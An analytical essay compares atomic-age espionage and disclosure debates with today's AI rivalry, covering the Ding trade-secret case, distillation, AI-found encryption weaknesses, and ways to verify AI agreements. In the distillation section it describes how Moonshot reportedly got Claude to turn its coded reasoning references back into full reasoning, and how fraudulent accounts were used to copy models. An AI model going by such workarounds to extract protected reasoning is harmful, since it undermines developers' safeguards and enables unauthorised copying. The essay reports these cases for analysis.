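| Holloway | 1994, 2018 | Soviet records, and Venona by 2018 | Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway |
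| Chace | 1996 | Some of both, but he leaves out the spying | A direct approach in 1945 might have changed the Cold War |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | 2021 | Both | Several causes doomed international control |

As Soviet evidence has appeared, historians have grown more doubtful that an earlier offer would have prevented the race, though Chace is an exception. Sherwin, Bernstein and Bundy learned from the American archives that Washington had not tried one, but those archives could not show how Stalin would have answered. Venona changed historians' views less than the Soviet records did, because the cables show what the spies delivered and almost nothing about what Stalin would have accepted.

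### Plokhy and Wellerstein

*The Nuclear Age* (2025), by the Harvard historian Serhii Plokhy, bears less directly on the question. It compares the countries that built bombs and, according to the Washington Examiner's review, *A Nuke Hope*, finds that fear was their main reason. In the interview *Serhii Plokhii on the History of the Nuclear Arms Race* (Soldatenko, Plokhii and Patja, 2025), Plokhy also cites prestige.

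If Stalin acted out of fear, an earlier offer could in principle have helped by making the Americans seem less threatening. But they would still have had the bomb, and reassurance about their intentions would not have helped if Stalin wanted a bomb for prestige. Americans were afraid too. StrategyPage's *Book Review* quotes a January 1946 warning by Groves that named an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons as one of the choices. Groves doubted that the Soviets could soon build a bomb, but even he could accept a form of control if it could be enforced.

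Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman hoped to see nuclear weapons outlawed in his lifetime. But the book is about how Truman's thinking about the bomb changed in office, as Ross explains in his review, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*. Truman might therefore have made a better offer in 1946 than in July 1945, although by 1946 Stalin had less reason to accept it.

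### If Roosevelt had told Stalin in 1944

If Roosevelt had followed Bohr's advice that autumn, he would have told Stalin privately that the project existed, roughly how far it had come, and that he wanted to discuss its control. The most likely immediate result would have been a better-funded Soviet project and a first test some months earlier.

Stalin would then have asked for terms, and Roosevelt had none ready. Bernstein speculates that if Roosevelt had lived, he might have given up secrecy in return for something, perhaps in Eastern Europe. In late 1944 this would have meant asking Stalin for concessions in countries his army was occupying, in exchange for information his spies were already sending him. According to Times Higher Education, Craig and Radchenko claim that Roosevelt himself intended to practise a form of atomic diplomacy. If they are right, an offer from him might have started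 the bargaining over the bomb that Bohr wanted to avoid.

Bundy was more hopeful. Chace quotes his view that Roosevelt, had he lived, would have taken the search for a workable agreement "to heart". This is in tension with Bundy's own finding that Roosevelt did more than anyone to prevent talks before Hiroshima. Roosevelt's remark to Mackenzie King in March 1945 that the time had come to tell the Soviets supports Bundy's view a little. But Roosevelt had also encouraged Bohr in private and then signed the Hyde Park note.

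An approach in 1944 might have done more for American-Soviet relations. In his memorandum to Truman after the September 1945 cabinet meeting, Acheson argued that the joint work of the Americans, British and Canadians must look to Moscow like "unanswerable evidence of an Anglo-American combination against them". Early disclosure would have ended the concealment, but Stalin would still have faced the combination. Unless Roosevelt had also invited the Soviets into some part of the work, he would have been officially telling Stalin that his allies had left him out.

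### If Truman had given a full account at Potsdam

Holloway still thinks Truman should have followed the Interim Committee's advice in July 1945, and should also have said that he knew about the Soviet project. Holloway thinks telling Stalin "what he already knew" might have reduced the bomb's poisonous effect on relations.

The evidence from Potsdam partly supports this. Stalin's interpreter recalled that Stalin only nodded at Truman's remark, and Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, heard him say only "thank you". A proposal for talks would have needed a proper reply and given the two governments an agreed subject to return to after Hiroshima. According to Holloway, they held no substantive discussion of the bomb between August 1945 and the opening of the United Nations talks in June 1946.

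If the Soviet memoirs of Potsdam are even roughly right, Stalin took Truman's vague remark as pressure, and he would probably have taken a fuller account as stronger pressure. Holloway says that if Stalin had asked for details and Truman had refused, Stalin would probably have seen the disclosure as a threat, though Holloway adds, "I don't know."

The best case for a full account therefore depends on what the Americans did next. At the London conference in September, according to notes that Bernstein quotes, Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes replied that Southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket, and that if Molotov didn't stop stalling he would pull out a bomb and "let you have it". Molotov laughed. Jokes like this from the Secretary of State would have given Stalin little reason to trust a friendly speech made in July.

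A Potsdam statement would not have prevented a Soviet bomb either. The United States had already successfully tested a bomb, so its monopoly was no longer hypothetical. Stalin might have ordered the crash programme in July instead of August, but a few weeks would have made almost no difference because the project was short of uranium.

### If the Soviet Union had had no spies

Suppose Roosevelt or Truman had made the same offers to a Soviet government with no sources inside the project, roughly the situation Bohr seems to have imagined.

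Any disclosure in 1944 would have been news to Stalin. But it would hardly have been a more convincing sign of good intentions, because the Americans already thought their secret was fairly safe, and Stalin would have had no stolen papers to check the president's account against.

The damage from American silence would have come all at once in August 1945, when Stalin learned that his allies had hidden the project from him for years.

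Without espionage, an offer would have been much riskier. Stalin's 1942 uranium programme owed a great deal to stolen British papers, although Flerov's letter and the captured German notebook might have led to a smaller one. By telling Stalin about the bomb in 1944, Roosevelt might have started a serious Soviet project instead of speeding one up. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the best estimates put the first Soviet test without help from spies in 1951 or 1952. That is slightly later than the uranium evidence suggests, but either way the bomb would have come within a few years.

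A longer monopoly would have given diplomats more time, but it would also have given the Americans less reason to hurry. The actual talks at the United Nations were close to deadlock within months, when the Soviet Union was still three years from having a bomb.

American politics might have changed more than Soviet policy. Without spies there would have been no Gouzenko affair, and Truman could have pursued control without headlines about atomic spy rings. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians disagree on how much the discovery of the spying affected American policy. Katherine Sibley, a historian of Soviet espionage in America, argues that it damaged trust, and Gregg Herken takes the opposite view. Polls from September 1945 support Herken, because most Americans opposed sharing the secret before they knew that anyone had stolen it.

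### If Washington had known how much had leaked

If the Americans had discovered Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Broda by the end of 1944, they could have reacted in two opposite ways.

If American leaders had known about Fuchs's papers and the reports from London, they might have decided that hiding the project from Stalin no longer made sense. Stimson could hardly have gone on advising Roosevelt to withhold information until the Soviets offered enough in return. Truman and Stalin could then have talked on the understanding that each knew about the other's project, which was the frankest conversation anyone proposed at the time.

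More probably, the Americans would have arrested the spies and tightened security. Groves would certainly have argued for it, and they still had the implosion method to protect, because Moscow did not learn about it until February 1945. If the arrests had stopped both Fuchs's and Hall's reports, Soviet scientists might have needed another year or two to build a plutonium bomb. The Americans might also have cut off the British again, since several of the leaks came through Britain.

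Knowing about the espionage probably would not have led American leaders to make an earlier offer. Roosevelt knew from September 1943 that spies were sending secrets to Moscow, and he later signed the Hyde Park note. In the cabinet meeting of September 1945, Stimson argued that "the secret will give itself away", but James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, still called it the property of the American people. Officials who thought the bomb belonged to the United States would probably have responded to a theft by guarding what was left.

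Moscow would also have found an offer harder to believe after arrests, because the arrests would have shown Stalin that the Americans knew they had lost the secret. The Americans could have made the offer before arresting anybody, but then Fuchs would have gone on working at Los Alamos while diplomats waited for an answer, and few governments would accept that in the middle of a war.

### Could the rivalry have been milder?

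Two diplomats who saw relations worsen in 1945 put less blame on the wartime secrecy than Bohr might have expected. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote that November that the Soviets had seen the bomb as an offset to the power of the Red Army, which must have revived "their old feeling of insecurity". His British colleague, Clark Kerr, thought Moscow became bitter when the bomb seemed to become an instrument of American policy. In the passages that Bernstein quotes, neither man mentions the allies' secrecy about the project. If Harriman was right, disclosure would have helped very little, and if Clark Kerr was right, the Americans could have helped by not using the bomb as a bargaining weapon, whether or not they had told Stalin about it earlier.

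The Americans would have given up very little by following a quieter policy in the autumn of 1945. Bernstein thinks the bomb may have helped to delay an election in Bulgaria and win places for more non-communist candidates, but it did not push the Soviets out of Eastern Europe. When Truman's budget director reminded him that October that he had an atomic bomb up his sleeve, Truman replied that he was not sure it could "ever be used". A quieter policy is therefore the easiest change to imagine, and the one most likely to have produced Bernstein's uneasy truce.

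Bundy's deal on numbers is harder to judge. It would have let Stalin have the bomb, which every plan for international control would have denied him. The New York Review of Books, in its review of Holloway's book, says Stalin suspected international control was a way to make the American monopoly permanent, and that he would have rejected the Baruch Plan even without its ban on vetoes. That objection would not have applied to Bundy's deal. But equal limits would have ended the American lead, unequal ones would have kept the Soviets behind, and Soviet diplomats dismissed production quotas in 1948. By then two years of failed talks had hardened both sides, so this is only weak evidence of how they would have responded in 1945.

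The aftermath of the Soviet test gives another reason for doubt. Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's finding that having the bomb did not make Stalin feel secure. He kept the test secret, and the Americans became more anxious when they detected it, before the Soviets had a significant atomic force. An agreed limit might have caused less alarm than a secret test. Chace expected the benefits of an agreement to appear mainly after Stalin's death in 1953, so the two countries would first have had to maintain it for eight years.

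## What does the case show about rivals in AI?

In 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets, and American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on a huge scale. If rivals already have sources inside one another's projects, an offer to disclose or limit a project could look as empty as telling Stalin what Fuchs had already reported. How far the comparison holds depends on what rivals have taken, and much of the evidence for that comes from the companies that say their work was taken.

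### What the courts have established

The best-established case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly working with two Beijing technology companies. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

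In August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but kept those for theft, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" to help the Chinese government when he took the files, according to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023. He was sentenced to a day less than 12 months in prison and is appealing. The case therefore proves theft by an insider with business plans in China, but not spying for the Chinese state.

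There is less evidence of state involvement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods the company considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. Its targets included drone manufacturers, but Anthropic mentions no AI laboratories among them. Google's analysts reported in September that hackers were increasingly targeting proprietary AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

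None of these accounts shows that a government has stolen a leading company's model. That is not very reassuring, because the Manhattan Project's security officers did not notice the leaks at Los Alamos.

### Copying through outputs

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September figures were much larger, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July by operators affiliated with Alibaba alone.

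The developers usually reached Claude through resellers, who opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Claude gives customers a coded reference to its full reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Anthropic says Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the reasoning, which Moonshot then used for training.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter. But on 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency made similar accusations against six companies. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

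China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson also described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). So, apart from the fraudulent accounts, part of the dispute is about whether the copying itself is wrong. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that some legal specialists think it probably falls short of theft, because a model's answers are unlikely to count as intellectual property.

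Someone who copies a model this way learns much less than a spy would. The answers show what a publicly sold model can do, but not what its maker is building next or how the maker plans to use it. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which the general public could not use.

The copying also exposed Chinese secrets to an American company. DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers. Anthropic says one request contained the full specifications and strategic objectives of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme. In 1946 the Americans had no comparable source of information about Soviet work.

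### What a thief still needs

The stolen bomb design was useless without uranium and reactors, and Ding's files had a similar limitation. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. A document from his Chinese start-up said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", but replicating it would have taken thousands of advanced chips.

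Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, would be closer to stealing a bomb than a drawing of one, because the thief could run the model at once on suitable computers without repeating the training. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Unlike with a stolen bomb, the owner would still have the original and might not notice the theft.

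A thief who stole a model's weights would still need a great many chips to run thousands of copies. The thief would not learn from the weights how to train a better model, and the stolen one would go out of date as its owner developed better ones.

| What is taken | What the thief still needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb design, 1945 | Uranium, graphite, reactors and chemical plants | Decrypted cables, Soviet records and confessions |
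| AI chip and data-centre designs | Thousands of advanced chips | Ding's convictions for theft, under appeal |
| Model outputs | A model to train and the computing power to train it | Accusations by companies and American agencies, which China rejects |
| Model weights | Chips to run the model | Google's report that hackers are after proprietary models |
| A mathematical weakness in encryption | Enough computing power to exploit it | Officials' fear of theft |

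### The cryptography dispute

The last row comes from a dispute that became public in the first week of December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the companies told the government. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it and use it to break encryption.

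The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser thought researchers should be careful about how they reveal such weaknesses, but she opposed slowing the research. Her paper *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. But two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her argument, and in 1944 Bohr had made much the same argument about the American lead.

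Secrecy could still delay rivals, as it might have done with the bomb. A year's delay in 1945 could not have made cities safe from atomic bombs, but a delay now would give people time to replace vulnerable encryption. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also planned to move their own systems by the middle of 2027 to newer encryption, which does not share the weaknesses.

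The statement disclosed that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, but it shared no technical details. Any rival now knows this much, just as every government knew after Hiroshima that a bomb could work. But if China already had a source inside one of the companies, silence would have kept the news mainly from people who needed to protect themselves.

### Do offers still mean anything?

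Offering to reveal what a rival has already taken can still be evidence of good intentions, if a hostile government would be less likely to make the offer. That condition is harder to meet now than in 1944, because Americans have publicly accused Chinese companies of copying their models. Beijing knows what the Americans think they have lost, so they would give up little by offering to describe a model that Chinese companies have been copying, and the offer would be weak evidence of good intentions.

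An offer to discuss unreleased models would mean more. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines these more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If Washington told Beijing about such decisions, it would give up information that customers cannot extract and show some restraint.

It is less clear who could make such an offer. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. Apart from his promise to Churchill, Roosevelt was free to speak for the whole Manhattan Project. A company cannot bind its government or its competitors, and a government can promise only what it can make companies do. VandeHei could not establish whether every laboratory had agreed to the pause on cryptography, though a foreign government with a source in each of them might know.

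The value of a promise of restraint depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on copying. The American agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. If so, an American pause would slow those companies too, because they would run out of better models to copy, and they would give up little by promising to pause as well. But Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks distillation may have helped them earlier and is not the main reason for their recent advances. If he is right, a Chinese promise would be a real concession, and the Americans would take a larger risk by pausing alone.

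Stolen model weights would weaken restraint in another way. If the Soviet Union had obeyed a 1946 ban on making bomb material, Fuchs's drawings would have been useless. But a ban on training new models would not stop anyone from running a stolen one, so an agreement would also have to cover the chips that run them.

### Spies as inspectors

Some proposals for AI agreements rely on intelligence to check compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that need little or no access to the other side's sites, including satellite images, whistleblowers, and data on energy use, customs and finance. It also lists inspections and reporting devices built into chips. The methods that need little or no access resemble the way governments checked the interwar naval treaties.

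Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But it is hard to tell from satellite images whether one is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Zaidi and Dafoe think a country can verify nuclear developments on its own more easily than AI developments, and that governments can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry.

A rival would need an informant or an intrusion to learn what happens inside a data centre, and anyone with that much access might be able to copy the model. By contrast, an agent at Hanford could have reported that the reactors were running without being able to steal a bomb. AI developers therefore have good reason to shut out the people whose reports might reassure a rival. This is a more severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

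In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would sabotage any rival project that threatened to produce a decisive lead in AI. They call this system of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and espionage is part of it. A state would begin by spying on the rival project, and could go on to covert cyberattacks and eventually to physical attacks on data centres. Since governments can only threaten projects they know about, the rivals' knowledge of each other's work would help to restrain them both.

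The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that states cannot observe one another's progress well enough for this. Counting chips and data centres might miss a breakthrough in method, and a false alarm might provoke an attack on a harmless project. The atomic case partly supports him, since Hiroshima seems to have surprised Stalin despite his excellent sources.

On the other hand, knowing how few bombs the Americans had probably helped to keep Stalin calm. Intelligence about a rival's AI probably would not have the same effect. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, and they see no obvious point at which this happens with AI. A report that a rival's model is weaker would be less reassuring than a low count of bombs, because the rival's next model might be the stronger one.
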